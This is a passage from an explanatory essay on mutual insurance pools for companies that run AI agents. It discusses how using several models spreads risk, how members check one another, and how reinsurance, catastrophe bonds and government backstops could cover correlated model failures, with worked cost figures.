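| 1 | 5% | $200 million | $10 million | $200 million |
| 2 | 9.75% | $100 million | $5 million | $100 million |
| 4 | 18.5% | $50 million | $2.5 million | $50 million |
| 20 | 64% | $10 million | $500,000 | $30 million |

Using four models instead of one cuts the fund the pool needs by three-quarters. The expected cost stays the same because failures are smaller but more frequent. More frequent claims would also regularly remind members to check one another's agents, although each member would have less at stake in each failure.

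Three developers supply most businesses, so a pool that allowed no more than five members per developer would have to turn away some good applicants or make them change suppliers. Members might also rely on the same model without realising it if they buy software from different vendors that both run on it. Zhu recommends mapping these dependencies before setting a price, and a pool would have to repeat the mapping whenever a vendor changed its model.

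Some companies could keep a second model ready and switch when the first fails. Leung and colleagues think this is likely to be one of the first remedies to spread, because companies can arrange it through their own contracts, but they warn that the spare capacity must actually exist. A pool could require each member to prove that it does by switching models once a year. Switching helps during an outage, but it can't recover payments that a faulty agent has already sent.

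Mixing models also makes it harder for members to judge one another. A company that runs the same model as another member knows how that model tends to behave and can spot a dangerous permission quickly. In the earlier pool of ten, a peer saved $20,000 a year by making another company careful and spent $15,000 to check it. If an unfamiliar model raised the cost of checking to $25,000, the peer would stop checking. Checks by AI agents are a partial exception, because an agent built on a different model is less likely to miss the same problems as the agent it checks. A pool with several models might therefore rely more on software and paid inspectors, and less on its members' own knowledge.

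### Who pays when the fund runs out?

Reinsurance is the usual protection against losses too large for a pool, and it works for the shipowners' clubs partly because ships rarely sink together. A reinsurer that covered fifty AI pools like the one above would be insuring a thousand companies. If they all used the same model, one fault could leave the reinsurer owing $170 million to each pool, or $8.5 billion in total. Leung and colleagues expect insurers to respond by capping what they pay for one developer's failure or excluding it altogether. A pool could then buy reinsurance for ordinary accidents, which it could afford to cover itself, but not for the failure most likely to ruin it.

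Catastrophe bonds would pass the loss to outside investors in exchange for a high yearly return. AI Frontiers suggests a return equal to the expected yearly loss plus four to six times that amount, or 10 to 14 percent a year for a bond with a 2 percent expected loss. If five leading developers each paid $10 million a year, they could fund roughly $350 million to $500 million of cover.

By the same formula, if the yearly chance of a shared failure is 1 percent, a bond providing $170 million of cover would cost the pool of twenty 5 to 7 percent of that amount, or $8.5 million to $11.9 million, a year. Each member would pay about $425,000 to $595,000, roughly doubling its $500,000 call, for cover that would pay out only $1.7 million a year on average. The price might have to be higher still, because an AI disaster would probably also lower the value of investors' technology shares. AI Frontiers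 suggests that investors could protect themselves by betting against those shares.

A bond also needs a clear trigger. If it paid only when a developer withdrew a model, the pool would get nothing for a fault that cost its members $200 million while the model stayed on sale. Waiting for courts to award damages would be more accurate but could take years. A third option is to pay once AI losses across the industry pass a set total. AI Frontiers acknowledges that this could weaken each developer's incentive to be careful, and proposes charging developers with worse safety ratings more to offset this. Those ratings would have the same weaknesses as the test scores.

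For an operators' pool, though, a bond that paid only for faults in a shared model would do little harm to monitoring. Members can't prevent such faults by inspecting one another, and they would still pay in full for accidents caused by loose permissions or missing approvals. They would have less reason to limit one another's losses when a model failed, so the pool would need to keep some of that cost itself. It would also have to decide which losses to attribute to the model, including those to which both the developer and the operator contributed, as when a faulty model sends money through an agent with far too much access.

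Governments can cover losses too large for any bond. Leung and colleagues compare six arrangements and say a government backstop has the highest moral hazard and is likely to appear last. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a backstop but wait for loss data before setting its terms. It prefers the layered approach of nuclear insurance to the federal terrorism scheme, which Trout and colleagues say works as a subsidy in practice. Trout and colleagues sketch a layered scheme for AI in which about $500 million of private cover would pay first, then an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars, then the government.

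Developers have much less reason to monitor each other if the government starts paying at a low level of losses. Suppose five developers split a $20 billion catastrophe equally, at $4 billion each. If one of them takes a precaution that lowers the yearly chance of the catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point, each of the others saves an expected $4 million a year. If the government pays everything above $500 million, each developer owes at most $100 million, and the same precaution saves each of the others only $100,000 a year.

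If the five could raise only $5 billion between them, the victims would lose the other $15 billion without a backstop, and the precaution would save each peer $1 million a year. A backstop that began at $5 billion would pay the victims the rest without changing the peers' saving. A backstop weakens monitoring only when it replaces money that members could have paid. However, developers would have a reason to understate what they could afford, and if a government set the threshold too high, some losses would go unpaid.

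The law would also have to define an AI catastrophe in advance. CSIS warns of disputes like the one between the drug company Merck and its insurers, who argued that a 2017 cyberattack was an act of war, which Merck's policies excluded. The dispute, over about $1.4 billion, wasn't settled until January 2024. If an AI pool had to wait that long for a backstop to pay, it would have to collect the money from its members in the meantime, and some of them might no longer exist.
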